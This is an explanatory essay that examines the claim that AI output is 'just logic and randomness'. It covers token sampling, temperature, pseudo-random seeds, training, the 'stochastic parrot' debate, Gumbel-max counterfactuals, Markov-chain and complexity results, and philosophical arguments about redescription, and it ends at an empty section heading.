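# Is AI Output "Just Logic and Randomness"? What the Description Explains and What It Leaves Out

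## What the claim says, and how a model turns numbers into text

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, pictures, sound or video on request. Large language models produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Each consists of a very large set of numbers (its weights) and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them. When somebody types a question, the program turns it into numbers, runs the procedure, and uses random numbers to select the words of the reply. The engineers who build these systems describe them the same way, and many people conclude that the output is "just logic and randomness".

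The claim has several versions. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna said in El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) that readers imagine a mind behind an AI's text when there are only numbers. Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, a write-up of a public debate, raised the possibility that language models are "just a mass of data and calculations". In the blog post *Humanity's Best Invention*, Miller (2026) reports the everyday version, that they are "fill-in-the-blank" machines with a layer of randomness added. Miller calls this a dig but grants that it isn't incorrect at a technical level.

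That concession shows why the claim's different meanings need to be separated. People use the same sentence to assert at least three different things, so someone can accept the technical account and still reject what people usually mean by the sentence.

As a statement about parts, "just logic and randomness" is the *composition claim* that the machine contains nothing but fixed computation and random draws. This is nearly beyond dispute. The one qualification is that a chatbot is more than its model. Psychologist Zhicheng Lin's *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists the hidden instructions, filters, search tools and stored conversations that companies add to the model, though these are software too.

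The stronger *explanation claim* is that anyone who knows about the computation and the draws already has the explanation of the output. On this view, arithmetic followed by a draw explains why a chatbot named Canberra as the capital of Australia. An obvious worry is that the same explanation would apply if the chatbot had named Sydney.

Then there is the *exclusion claim*, which is about what the machine lacks. Since there is only computation and chance in there, the model has no representations of anything, no abstraction and no reasoning. "Only numbers" usually means this. It may be true, but it doesn't follow from the parts list without some further argument, and in principle somebody could open up a model and check. Evidence has to decide the explanation claim and the exclusion claim. (Whether models are conscious is a different question again, and none of the three assertions settles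 it.)

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "table" is usually one token, while a rare word may split into three or four. The full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, often has around 100,000 entries, each with its own number.

Generation begins with a forward pass, one run of the network from input to output with the weights held fixed. The program replaces each input token with a long list of numbers and sends these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by some of the weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and mixes in numbers from earlier positions in the text, so the computation at the word "bank" can depend on a "river" three sentences back. The network then outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative, and they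 don't add up to a fixed total.

A function with the name softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, a positive number that the user or the company sets, then the probability of token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. A vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0, is enough to show what temperature does:

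| Token | Logit | Probability at *T* = 2 | at *T* = 1 | at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| C | 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Temperature changes the ratio between the tokens' probabilities but never their ranking. A is about 2.7 times (*e*) as probable as B at temperature 1 and about 7.4 times (*e* squared) as probable at 0.5.

The next step, sampling, is the random part. The program lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and draws a random number in that range. At temperature 1, A occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.67, B the stretch from there to 0.91, and C the rest, so a draw of 0.70 selects B. At temperature 0.5, A's stretch reaches to 0.87, so the same draw selects A. The result changes only because of the temperature setting, since the logits and the random number are the same in both cases.

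As the temperature falls towards zero, A's share approaches 1. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at zero, and software treats "temperature zero" as an instruction to skip the draw and always take the token with the largest logit. This is called greedy decoding. It should give the same text on every run, but the output of commercial systems often varies even then. Other rules fall between greedy decoding and a draw from all the tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most probable tokens until their shares reach a set total and discards the rest. With a total of 0.9 in the example at temperature 1, C drops out, and A and B take up about 0.73 and 0.27 of the line.

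Lin distinguishes between the distribution a model has learned and the particular sample a decoding rule produces from it, a distinction the slogans tend to blur. A single reply is only one sample, and a flat, cautious tone in it may owe much to a low temperature and a long hidden instruction, both chosen by the company.

The random numbers usually come from a pseudo-random generator, a small piece of arithmetic that starts from one number, the seed, and produces a list that looks patternless. A toy version multiplies its last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7 it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on, and dividing each of these by 16 yields the draws 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5, 0.6875 and 0.625. Anybody who starts again from 7 gets the same list. Real generators run far longer before repeating and pass statistical tests that this one would fail, but the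 seed still fixes every number that follows. In most systems, then, the "randomness" in "logic and randomness" is itself logic, applied to a starting number that the user had no reason to know.

After the draw, the program appends the new token to the text and runs the whole network again on the longer input. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end or the reply hits a length limit. A token drawn by chance therefore affects the rest of the reply, but the weights determine which tokens are likely to follow it. Suppose a model has produced "The capital of Australia is", with 0.95 of the probability on "Canberra" and 0.02 on "not", and the draw lands on "not". The input is now "The capital of Australia is not", and a good model will give "Sydney" a high logit.

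### Where the weights come from

The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives an enormous body of text and computes probabilities for each next token. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the token that actually came next. In the three-token example at temperature 1, the penalty is 0.41 if the next token was A, 1.41 if it was B, and 2.41 if it was C. If it was B, calculus gives the rate at which the penalty rises as each logit rises (the token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct token): 0.67 for A, −0.76 for B, and 0.09 for C. Lowering the logits of A and C and raising that of B therefore reduces the penalty. The training program works backwards through the layers to find a small change to every weight that would have this effect,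 makes the change, and moves on to the next batch of text. The procedure doesn't specify what the weights should hold, so after trillions of tokens they hold whatever lowered the penalty, which may be grammar, geography, or a lot of memorised boilerplate.

The makers of current chatbots then train them on examples of instructions with good responses, and afterwards apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several complete answers by sampling, each answer is scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the higher-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code runs. At this stage the model has no existing text to match. An answer that no person ever wrote becomes more probable if it scores well,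 so a current model no longer only imitates text. As Lin stresses, this later training changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so it isn't a separate part that could be removed.

The journalist Kelsey Piper examined the claim that AI "only predicts the next word" in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). She installed GPT-2, an old model that had only been pretrained, and typed in a question about who was president in 1880. The model continued the sentence in the style of a history textbook, with made-up facts about a president who resigned. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 produced a story about a Mrs. Taylor and her letters, whereas a modern chatbot attempts the poem. Piper concluded that today's systems are "not, in fact, simply next-token predictors".

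One reader replied underneath that this was plainly wrong: every language model at every stage outputs next-token predictions, fine-tuning merely shifts the distribution, and almost all the information is in the base model anyway. The disagreement is partly about what "next-token predictor" means. The reader is right if it describes the form of the output, since a chatbot fresh from reinforcement learning still emits one probability distribution per step. Piper has the better case if it describes what the probabilities estimate. After pretraining, 0.67 is roughly a forecast of how a text from the training data would continue. After reinforcement learning, it no longer forecasts any text, and training produced that number because answers with that token in that place tended to score well. Piper's demonstration is weaker than her argument, though, because GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards,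 as she says herself, and comparing it with a modern chatbot mixes the effect of later training with the effect of size. Neither she nor the reader measures how much of a model's ability comes from each stage.

Both training stages act on weights, and the weights shape the network's internal activity, which consists of the lists of numbers that appear between input and logits during a forward pass. A learned representation is a pattern in that activity, acquired in training, that carries information about something and that the network uses in producing its output. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are" even though "cabinet" is singular. If some pattern in the middle layers is present when the subject is plural and absent when it is singular, and if the later layers use it to raise the logit of "are" over "is", then the network has a representation of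 grammatical number. Researchers test for the information with a probe, a small model trained to read it off the internal activity. They test for the use with an intervention, in which they deliberately change the activity and check whether the output changes to match. The word "representation" could easily suggest more than this. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, recall the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 warning about programmers who name the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. The definition above is meant not to depend on the name, since both tests would give the same results if a researcher renamed the pattern G0034.

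### Pictures out of noise

Chance seems to play a larger role in image generators, because many of them start from pure random noise. The common design is the diffusion model. In training, a program mixes random noise into a real picture in a known proportion, and the network has to estimate the noise from the mixture. For a single pixel of brightness 0.8, a typical mixing rule with a quarter of the signal strength left gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.87 × *e*, where *e* is the random noise. If *e* is −0.4, the mixture is about 0.05. A network that estimated *e* perfectly could recover the 0.8. With this much noise it can't, because many different pictures could have produced the same mixture, and its best estimate amounts to a blurry average of them. Generation therefore proceeds in small steps. The program fills a grid with pure noise, the network estimates the noise in it, and the program removes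 a little of that noise. The estimating and removing repeat dozens of times until a picture is left. At each step the network also receives the user's caption, which shifts its estimate towards pictures that fit the words. A seed fixes the starting grid. Some versions add a little fresh noise at each step, while others add none, in which case the seed, caption and settings determine the whole picture.

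### "Stochastic parrot"

The best-known form of the claim comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which predates ChatGPT. Its subtitle asks whether language models can be too big. Its table of recent systems runs from BERT, with 340 million weights in 2019, to Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion in 2021, and a large part of the paper concerns energy use, biased data and datasets too large to document. Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google, lost her job there in a dispute over the paper (the company described this as accepting a resignation). In the paper, "language model" means a system trained on string prediction, or guessing a token from the text around it.

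*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* explains its title phrase late, in a passage about readers. Its example is GPT-3, which two other researchers had prompted about a Russian mercenary group. The model continued in neat questions and answers, giving the group's leader a detailed military career. The paper argues that such text seems coherent because readers automatically imagine an author with beliefs and intentions, although no such author exists. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilistic information about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means random.) On this account, the model produces text without an intention to communicate, a "model of the world", or a model of the reader's state of mind.

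Bender and colleagues supported this with a theoretical argument and an empirical one. The theoretical argument is that the training data is only form, and meaning can't be learned from form alone. Bender also makes this point with a story about an octopus that observes the messages between two people. The empirical argument is that when researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding, they found that the systems of the day had relied heavily on those cues. This is good evidence about systems from around 2019 but, on its own, weak evidence about later ones.

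The word "just" isn't in the famous sentence, but Bender used it when she explained the metaphor at the time. People take the computer to be saying something, she told Tech Brew (2021), "when in fact the computer just reproduced the patterns", and the point of the metaphor was that they should not be fooled. Popular use kept the "just" and dropped most of the rest. In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models produce writing by "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", not by thinking. Piper singles out this passage for attack. As Lin fairly describes it, phrases such as "stochastic parrot" began as arguments with a limited scope and became folk theories once people detached them from that scope and used them as general accounts of what these systems are or could ever be.

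In 2026 Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, tried to restore the original scope of "stochastic parrot". Bender told IEEE Spectrum in June that the phrase was never a label for all AI. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, she said it was not an insult but a description of large language models, systems that produce fluent patterns of language without understanding what they mean. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, so there would be little sense in calling all of it a parrot. Mitchell, who had signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", published a post titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". According to the LessWrong essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she distinguishes language models from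 "AI systems", which do not count as parrots, and defends the phrase as a guard against treating machines as people. The essay accepts that this danger is real but doubts that the phrase was coined to make that point. It also calls the critique philosophically "undead", refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others, because nobody had defined it clearly.

The narrower scope doesn't clearly cover language models inside larger systems that search the web, run code and feed the results back in as input, which is how most people now meet them. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the 2021 paper, said in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* that he was stepping back from the parrot as a description of such agentic systems, though he still applies it to the text itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the original passage sentence by sentence and finds that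 its three denials are not equally secure. He largely accepts the denial of intention, since a model has no message of its own to send. He has most difficulty with the denial of any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies put so much effort into fitting the output to an imagined reader, most clearly through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Salvaggio reads the passage about a "model of the world" as a claim about what the text is grounded on, not about what the machine may contain. This reading helps clarify what would test the claim. A probe that finds information about some state of affairs inside a network wouldn't refute the 2021 claim, since the network might not use that information when it writes. An intervention comes closer to refuting it. If researchers alter the internal pattern that represents that state of affairs and the text changes to match, then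 the text depended on that pattern, and was "grounded" in at least one plain sense. Salvaggio could still answer that the network models only its own closed world of language, which is different from the world we live in. Calling "stochastic parrot" a description doesn't exempt it from such tests, because descriptions can be wrong, and researchers can check whether a model really produces text "haphazardly".

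## What mathematics says about a function combined with random numbers

One equation is enough to state the composition claim exactly. The sampling procedure in the previous section mixes the claim's two ingredients, because the logits set the stretches of the line and a random number then lands on one of them. A method known as the Gumbel-max trick produces tokens with the same probabilities and keeps the ingredients apart. The program draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's logit, and takes the token with the largest total:

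next token = argmaxᵢ (*z*ᵢ + *U*ᵢ)

Here "argmax" means the token with the largest sum. The noise terms *U*ᵢ are independent random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a number below *x* is exp(−exp(−*x*)). At temperatures other than 1, *z*ᵢ/*T* replaces *z*ᵢ. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) independently used the trick to rewrite a language model as a set of equations in which *U* is the only source of randomness.

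### A text as a function of its noise

Adding Gumbel noise and taking the maximum gives softmax probabilities because it is equivalent to a race between random waiting times. A Gumbel number is minus the logarithm of a random waiting time, of the kind that describes how long an atom takes to decay. The token with the largest *z*ᵢ + *U*ᵢ is therefore the one whose waiting time, divided by exp(*z*ᵢ), is shortest. Dividing by exp(*z*ᵢ) gives the waiting time for an event that happens at an average rate of exp(*z*ᵢ). When such events are independent, the chance that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. For token *i*, this is exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), the softmax formula.

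Take the three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 again, and suppose the noise comes out as 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3.

| Token | Noise | Total with logits 2, 1, 0 | Total with logits 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

B wins at first, although A is the more probable token. If a change in the prompt raises A's logit to 3 and the noise stays the same, A wins, as it would with any logit above 2.3. The change in the computation therefore accounts for the whole difference between the two outcomes.

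For a complete reply, the program repeats this with fresh noise at each step. Every token depends on the prompt, the earlier tokens and the noise, and the earlier tokens depend on the same things in turn. Substituting each step into the next leaves

text = *F*(prompt, *U*)

where *F* is a fixed function that the weights and the decoding settings determine. Once the noise is fixed, so is the text. Decoding rules such as top-p don't disturb this, since they are fixed operations on the logits, and Ravfogel and colleagues simply count them as part of the forward pass. So the composition claim, read as a claim about the model and its sampler, is exactly right.

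The equation also implies that if one of two tokens has a logit higher by *d*, the noise makes the model choose the other with probability 1/(1 + exp(*d*)). That probability is 27% for a difference of 1, under 1% for a difference of 5, and about 1 in 22,000 for a difference of 10. A model can therefore use randomness at every step and still write the same word nearly every time.

The split into function and noise isn't unique. Drawing a point on a line gives the same probabilities as the Gumbel method but can give different answers about what would have been selected if the logits had been different. With logits 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, a draw of 0.85 selects B, whose stretch runs from 0.67 to 0.91. If A's logit had been 0 instead of 2, the stretches would end at 0.21 for A, 0.79 for B and 1 for C, and the same draw would select C. This is odd because only A's logit changed. It can't happen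 under the Gumbel method, because B's total was already higher than C's and neither total has changed.

Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability. The output switches to another token only if that token's probability has risen relative to that of the token originally drawn. In their example, a model that gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and drew A, will still draw A if the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if each token's noise is independent, follows the same distribution and is added to its score, then with more than two tokens only Gumbel noise yields softmax probabilities. But a sampler doesn't have to add noise, and other mechanisms are stable too. A running program's code determines which mechanism it uses. Someone who has only the model's probabilities can't work out the mechanism, and so can't say what a particular reply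 would have been after a different prompt.

A separate objection, from *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), is that the noise attaches to tokens rather than to what they mean. In the paper's example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Given that choice, the noise for the token "2" was probably high, so reusing it to work out what the model would have done on meeting a lion makes "2" more likely there as well. In the lion scene, though, option 2 is to face the animal. The noise favours a symbol and carries no information about caution or courage. Pona and colleagues offer this as a criticism of replaying noise token by token, as the experiments described later do, but it also implies that if a model is cautious in both scenes, the caution comes from *F*.

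### Every source of text fits the description

An exact description can still explain very little. The trouble with this one is that it fits any source of finite texts whatsoever. The reason is the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

*p*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) = *p*(*w*₁) × *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *p*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The equation is an identity, so it holds however the text was produced. Suppose a historian answers questions by e-mail, and each reply she might type to a given question has some probability. The chain rule turns those probabilities into next-token probabilities, and the Gumbel-max trick turns these into a fixed function plus noise. The resulting formula would match her replies in every statistical respect, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the archives she had worked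 in. Good and bad historians both have such a formula, so having one doesn't distinguish them.

A smaller example shows what next-token probabilities can contain. A device first picks a fruit (apple with probability 0.3, orange with 0.1, pear with 0.6) and then writes it with its article. Its next-token probabilities are 0.4 for "an" and 0.6 for "a" as the first token, and after "an" they are 0.75 for "apple" and 0.25 for "orange". A second device that used these probabilities to draw the article first and then the fruit would write the same phrases equally often, so nobody who saw only the phrases could tell which device wrote them.

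The 0.4 for "an" is the total probability of the fruits that could follow it. The survey *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) gives the general form, in which each next-token probability requires summing over everything that could come later. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) stress in *Thinking into the Future* that left to right is only one possible order. One could also write the fruit's probability first and then the article's probability given the fruit, which would always be 1.

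*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) answers a common argument that a system which only ever picks the next word can't take account of where the sentence is going. ("Autoregressive" means producing each token from the ones before it.) An energy-based model scores each complete text and makes high-scoring texts more probable, so it takes the whole text into account by construction. The paper proves that every energy-based model has exactly one equivalent next-token model, and vice versa. In the equivalent next-token model, a token's logit is its own immediate score plus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores of everything that could follow. If "an apple" scores ln 3, "an orange" ln 1 and "a pear" ln 6, the logit of "an" is ln(3 + 1), about 1.39, and that of "a" is ln 6, about 1.79. Softmax turns these logits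 into probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

So the format allows looking ahead, but that doesn't mean any actual network does it. Calculating the second term exactly takes a number of operations that grows exponentially with the length of the text, and a network has to approximate it from the preceding tokens alone. According to Blondel and colleagues, the next-token function has to represent both the local score and an estimate of all possible futures. They confirmed the equivalence by training both kinds of model on artificial languages small enough for exact sums, and the two reached the same minimum loss. This is good evidence for the theorem, but it doesn't show what happens at the scale of a chatbot.

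### Too many contexts for a table

People sometimes call a language model "just a Markov chain", a process that moves between states at random, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that the label is correct for any autoregressive model with a fixed vocabulary and a fixed context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take as input. Each state is the entire text in the window, whereas the name suggests a crude text generator that looks only at the last word or two (an n-gram model). With a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a window of *K*, there are about *T*ᴷ states.

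The smallest example from Zekri and colleagues has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens. The possible states are the strings of one, two or three digits, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. From "10" the chain can go to "100" or "101". From "101", which fills the window, it drops the first digit and goes to "010" or "011". A table of all transitions has 14 × 14 = 196 entries, but only 28 can be above zero because each state has two successors. Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on 40 digits generated by a parity rule, in which the sum of three digits determines the next one. They then ran the network on every possible input and wrote out its full table of transition probabilities.

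A Markov chain of this sort, left to run forever, settles into long-run frequencies that don't depend on the prompt, and the temperature affects how fast it settles. The toy model took about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, and at 0.2 it hadn't settled after a million. But a chatbot stops after a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, long before the prompt stops affecting its output, and people want to know how its reply depends on the prompt.

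For GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues estimate about 10⁹⁶³² possible non-zero transitions, against 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. The observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no machine could store a table of these transitions, and the training data could have covered only a tiny fraction of it. Newer models have more data, but their context windows have grown too. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) reports about 15 trillion training tokens for Meta's LLaMA-3 family and context windows of up to 128,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that window allows about 10⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. The training text is 30 times larger than GPT-3's, while the exponent is more than 60 times larger.

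Nearly all of these states are gibberish that nobody will ever type, but even the sensible ones are too numerous for training to fill in a table of them. Suppose that only two tokens would make sense at each point in a text, which is surely too few. A prompt of 100 tokens could still take 2¹⁰⁰ sensible forms, or about 10³⁰, and training on 10¹³ tokens would cover almost none of them. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but most longer prompts have no stored entry to look up, so the model has to generalise, using its weights to compute probabilities for a text that never occurred in training.

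According to Baptista and colleagues, two design choices make this possible. First, the network uses the same weights for every position and every length of input. With separate weights for each of 10,000 or more positions, there would be too little data to set them all, and anything learned about a short sentence wouldn't help with a longer one that means the same. Second, the network replaces tokens with points in a space of many dimensions. Tokens are arbitrary labels, so label 4,071 isn't "near" label 4,072 in any useful way. Points have distances between them, so a function fitted at some points gives values in between.

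However, the set-up doesn't guarantee sensible distances. Baptista and colleagues note that training doesn't require two synonyms to end up close together, and one may even consist of more tokens than the other.

The size argument therefore rules out one version of the exclusion claim, that a model merely looks up stored continuations. It doesn't show that the model generalises well or that its generalising involves abstraction. A model that ignored its input and always gave "the" a probability of 6% would also make predictions for texts it had never seen.

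### What randomness adds to computing power

*Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro, 1956) showed that the ability to flip coins doesn't let a computer solve problems that an ordinary computer can't solve at all. Suppose a coin-flipping machine gives the right answer with a probability above one half. An ordinary machine can run the same program on every possible sequence of one flip, then of two flips, then of three, and track the share of sequences that lead to each answer. Eventually one answer's share passes one half, and that answer is the right one, though this may take far too long to be practical.

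The theorem requires the coin's probability of heads to be a computable number. Otherwise, the digits of that probability could encode the solutions to a problem that no algorithm can solve, and a machine could read them by flipping the coin enough times. The coin would then be supplying information about the problem, whereas the random number generators in AI software supply none about the question being asked.

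A more recent result concerns computers with very little memory. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. BPL is the same class for computers that may also flip coins and may err with a small fixed probability. A typical BPL problem is to estimate where a random walk on a network of *n* points will be after *n* steps. Coins make this easy, since the machine can take the walk many times while remembering little more than its present position. Researchers had long believed that L = BPL, meaning that coins don't add to the problems such a computer can solve, but they could prove it only by assuming other unproven statements. In October 2026 one of OpenAI's models proved it, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in his post *The Mathocalypse*.

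Language models use far more memory than this, so L = BPL does not directly apply to them. Neither result concerns speed, and random choices often make programs simpler and faster. Sampling also gives a chatbot varied replies, and someone who can check answers may draw twenty and keep the one that works. Any fixed list of twenty seeds would work for drawing those answers. None of this makes randomness a source of competence in its own right. When a model solves an equation, its success has to be explained by the function and by whatever checks the answers.

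### Where the token-by-token format does constrain a model

By the chain rule, next-token probabilities exist for every distribution over texts, but a network also has to compute them in a reasonable time. Chu-Cheng Lin and colleagues (2021) show in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that some distributions require more computation per token than standard models can do. The computation these models do per token is polynomial, meaning that it grows like some fixed power of the text's length.

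Suppose each text in a collection is a logic puzzle, with a long list of conditions on yes-or-no variables followed by a set of values that meets them all. A finished text is easy to check by putting the values into the conditions. But giving the right probabilities for the first value requires working out whether any solution begins with "yes", and nobody has a fast general method for doing that. As with "an" and the fruits, the first token depends on a sum over everything that could follow, but here the sum is intractable. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, more data and training don't help unless the model's size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

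This limit is real, but it supports the exclusion claim less than it may seem to, because under the same assumptions no other efficient program can solve all such puzzles either. The format does turn an easy job, checking a complete text, into a hard one. Lin and colleagues discuss alternatives that avoid this limit, each with a drawback. Energy-based models score complete texts but are slow to sample from. A model with hidden intermediate steps can sample quickly, but the probability of a given final text is hard to compute. A chatbot that writes pages of reasoning before a short answer seems similar to the second kind.

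A single forward pass has a tighter limit. Every token gets the same number of layers, whether it is the "of" in "United States of America" or the answer to a hard sum. Noci and colleagues say this may be a handicap when a difficult token needs more computation. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out what written steps contribute. A transformer is the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, and a chain of thought is intermediate text that it writes before answering.

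A person can track a ball hidden under one of five cups by following a list of swaps one at a time. A network with a fixed number of layers has to answer after a fixed number of stages, however long the list is, and complexity theorists believe that no such network can get this right for lists of every length. If the network can write down the ball's position after each swap, each step is easy because it needs only the last position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that with a number of intermediate steps proportional to the input's length, a transformer can solve every problem that, like this one, can be worked through step by step with a fixed amount of memory. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), a paper in favour of a rival design, summarises the theory in the same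 way, describing transformers as limited on their own and more powerful with enough intermediate steps.

These theorems describe what happens as problems get longer, so a large network may well track 50 swaps in a single pass and fail at 5,000. They also concern what some setting of the weights could do, and training might never find that setting. But they show that the tokens a model has already written serve as working memory, so an estimate of its abilities from one forward pass will be too low.

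The remaining constraints come from training. In pretraining, the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. In use, the earlier tokens are its own. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, object that a model trained this way never learns to handle errors that build up as it writes. If each token were right with probability 0.99 and one mistake ruined the answer, a 100-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. Both assumptions are doubtful, since a model can notice a slip and correct it in the next sentence. Training on the model's own output addresses the problem directly. Jelassi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning does this, but they find that it makes the model's probabilities less reliable. They propose a method that compares features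 of whole generated passages with those of real ones.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, describes a subtler failure. The test uses a star-shaped map with several arms of equal length leading out from a centre. The network receives the connections in shuffled order, along with the centre and the end point of one arm, and must write the route from the centre to that end point. Only the first step is difficult, because each later step follows the one available connection.

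Teacher forcing undermines the training because the network always sees the correct first step when it predicts the second. It quickly learns to predict every token except the first step by following connections, and then gets almost no guidance on how to choose that first step. In tests it chose an arm at random, so with five arms it was right about one time in five, even on maps just like those in training. The network did learn the task when it was trained to write the route backwards from the end point, which makes every step a simple look-up.

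Blondel and colleagues reply that, by their equivalence, the best possible solution under teacher forcing does look ahead, so the failure must come from the difficulty of reaching that solution rather than from the objective. I think the two results are compatible, and the dispute is mostly about what to blame for the failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed that ordinary training can miss a solution that exists, and the equivalence theorem assumes that training finds the optimum.

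The practical lesson is about the training procedure and doesn't automatically apply to models later trained with rewards for complete correct answers.

### Which function a network has learned

These theorems all hold for whole classes of functions, so the Gumbel equation and the Markov chain have the same form for a network with random weights as for the best model on the market. Even the results about ability show only that a capable model exists. Blondel and colleagues show that for any way of scoring complete texts, there is some transformer whose logits come as close as one likes to the ideal ones, provided its internal lists of numbers are long enough for the vocabulary. Whether a particular training run came anywhere near that transformer depends on the weights it produced.

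Knowing all the output probabilities wouldn't show how the network computes them, either. The device that starts from a fruit and the device that starts from an article have identical probabilities but work differently inside. Zekri and colleagues could write out the complete table for the toy network with 14 states and compare it with the parity rule, but nobody can do that for a table with 10⁹⁶³² transitions. To find out what a large model has learned, researchers have to examine its weights and internal activity, or choose test inputs on which rival functions would give different outputs.

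## Philosophical arguments about what a low-level description explains

The exclusion claim moves from "it consists of arithmetic and random draws" to "that is all it does". This step is invalid without the further premise that nothing made of arithmetic and random draws could have representations, abstraction or reasoning. The claim therefore depends on a list of a model's parts being enough to settle what the model can't do, in which case nobody would need to look inside it.

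In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "redescription fallacy" for denying that a system has some capacity merely because its workings can be described in less abstract terms. For example, a piano can be described as a collection of hammers that strike strings, but it can still produce harmony. Harmony is a relation between notes, and the hammers produce it when they sound the right notes together.

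Millière and Buckner accept the inference from a system's low-level description to its lack of an ability when there is evidence that systems of that sort are inherently incapable of it. They object only when that evidence is missing. Many sensible arguments have this form. For example, a clockwork toy contains only springs and gears, which can't pick up radio waves, so it isn't receiving a radio station. Complexity theory supplies a similar premise about language models. If no network with a fixed number of layers can track a ball under cups through sequences of swaps of every length, then a model that manages it must be writing down intermediate steps.

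The missing premise isn't absurd, but it needs support. One attempt is a 2024 proof by Iris van Rooij and colleagues. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes the proof as showing that recreating human-level cognition by computation would be intractable even under ideal conditions. Kempt and Lavie doubt that this settles much, because models already correct their own reasoning. The proof also concerns human cognition as a whole, and a network could fall far short of that and still represent whether the subject of a sentence is plural.

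### Pegs, levels and patterns

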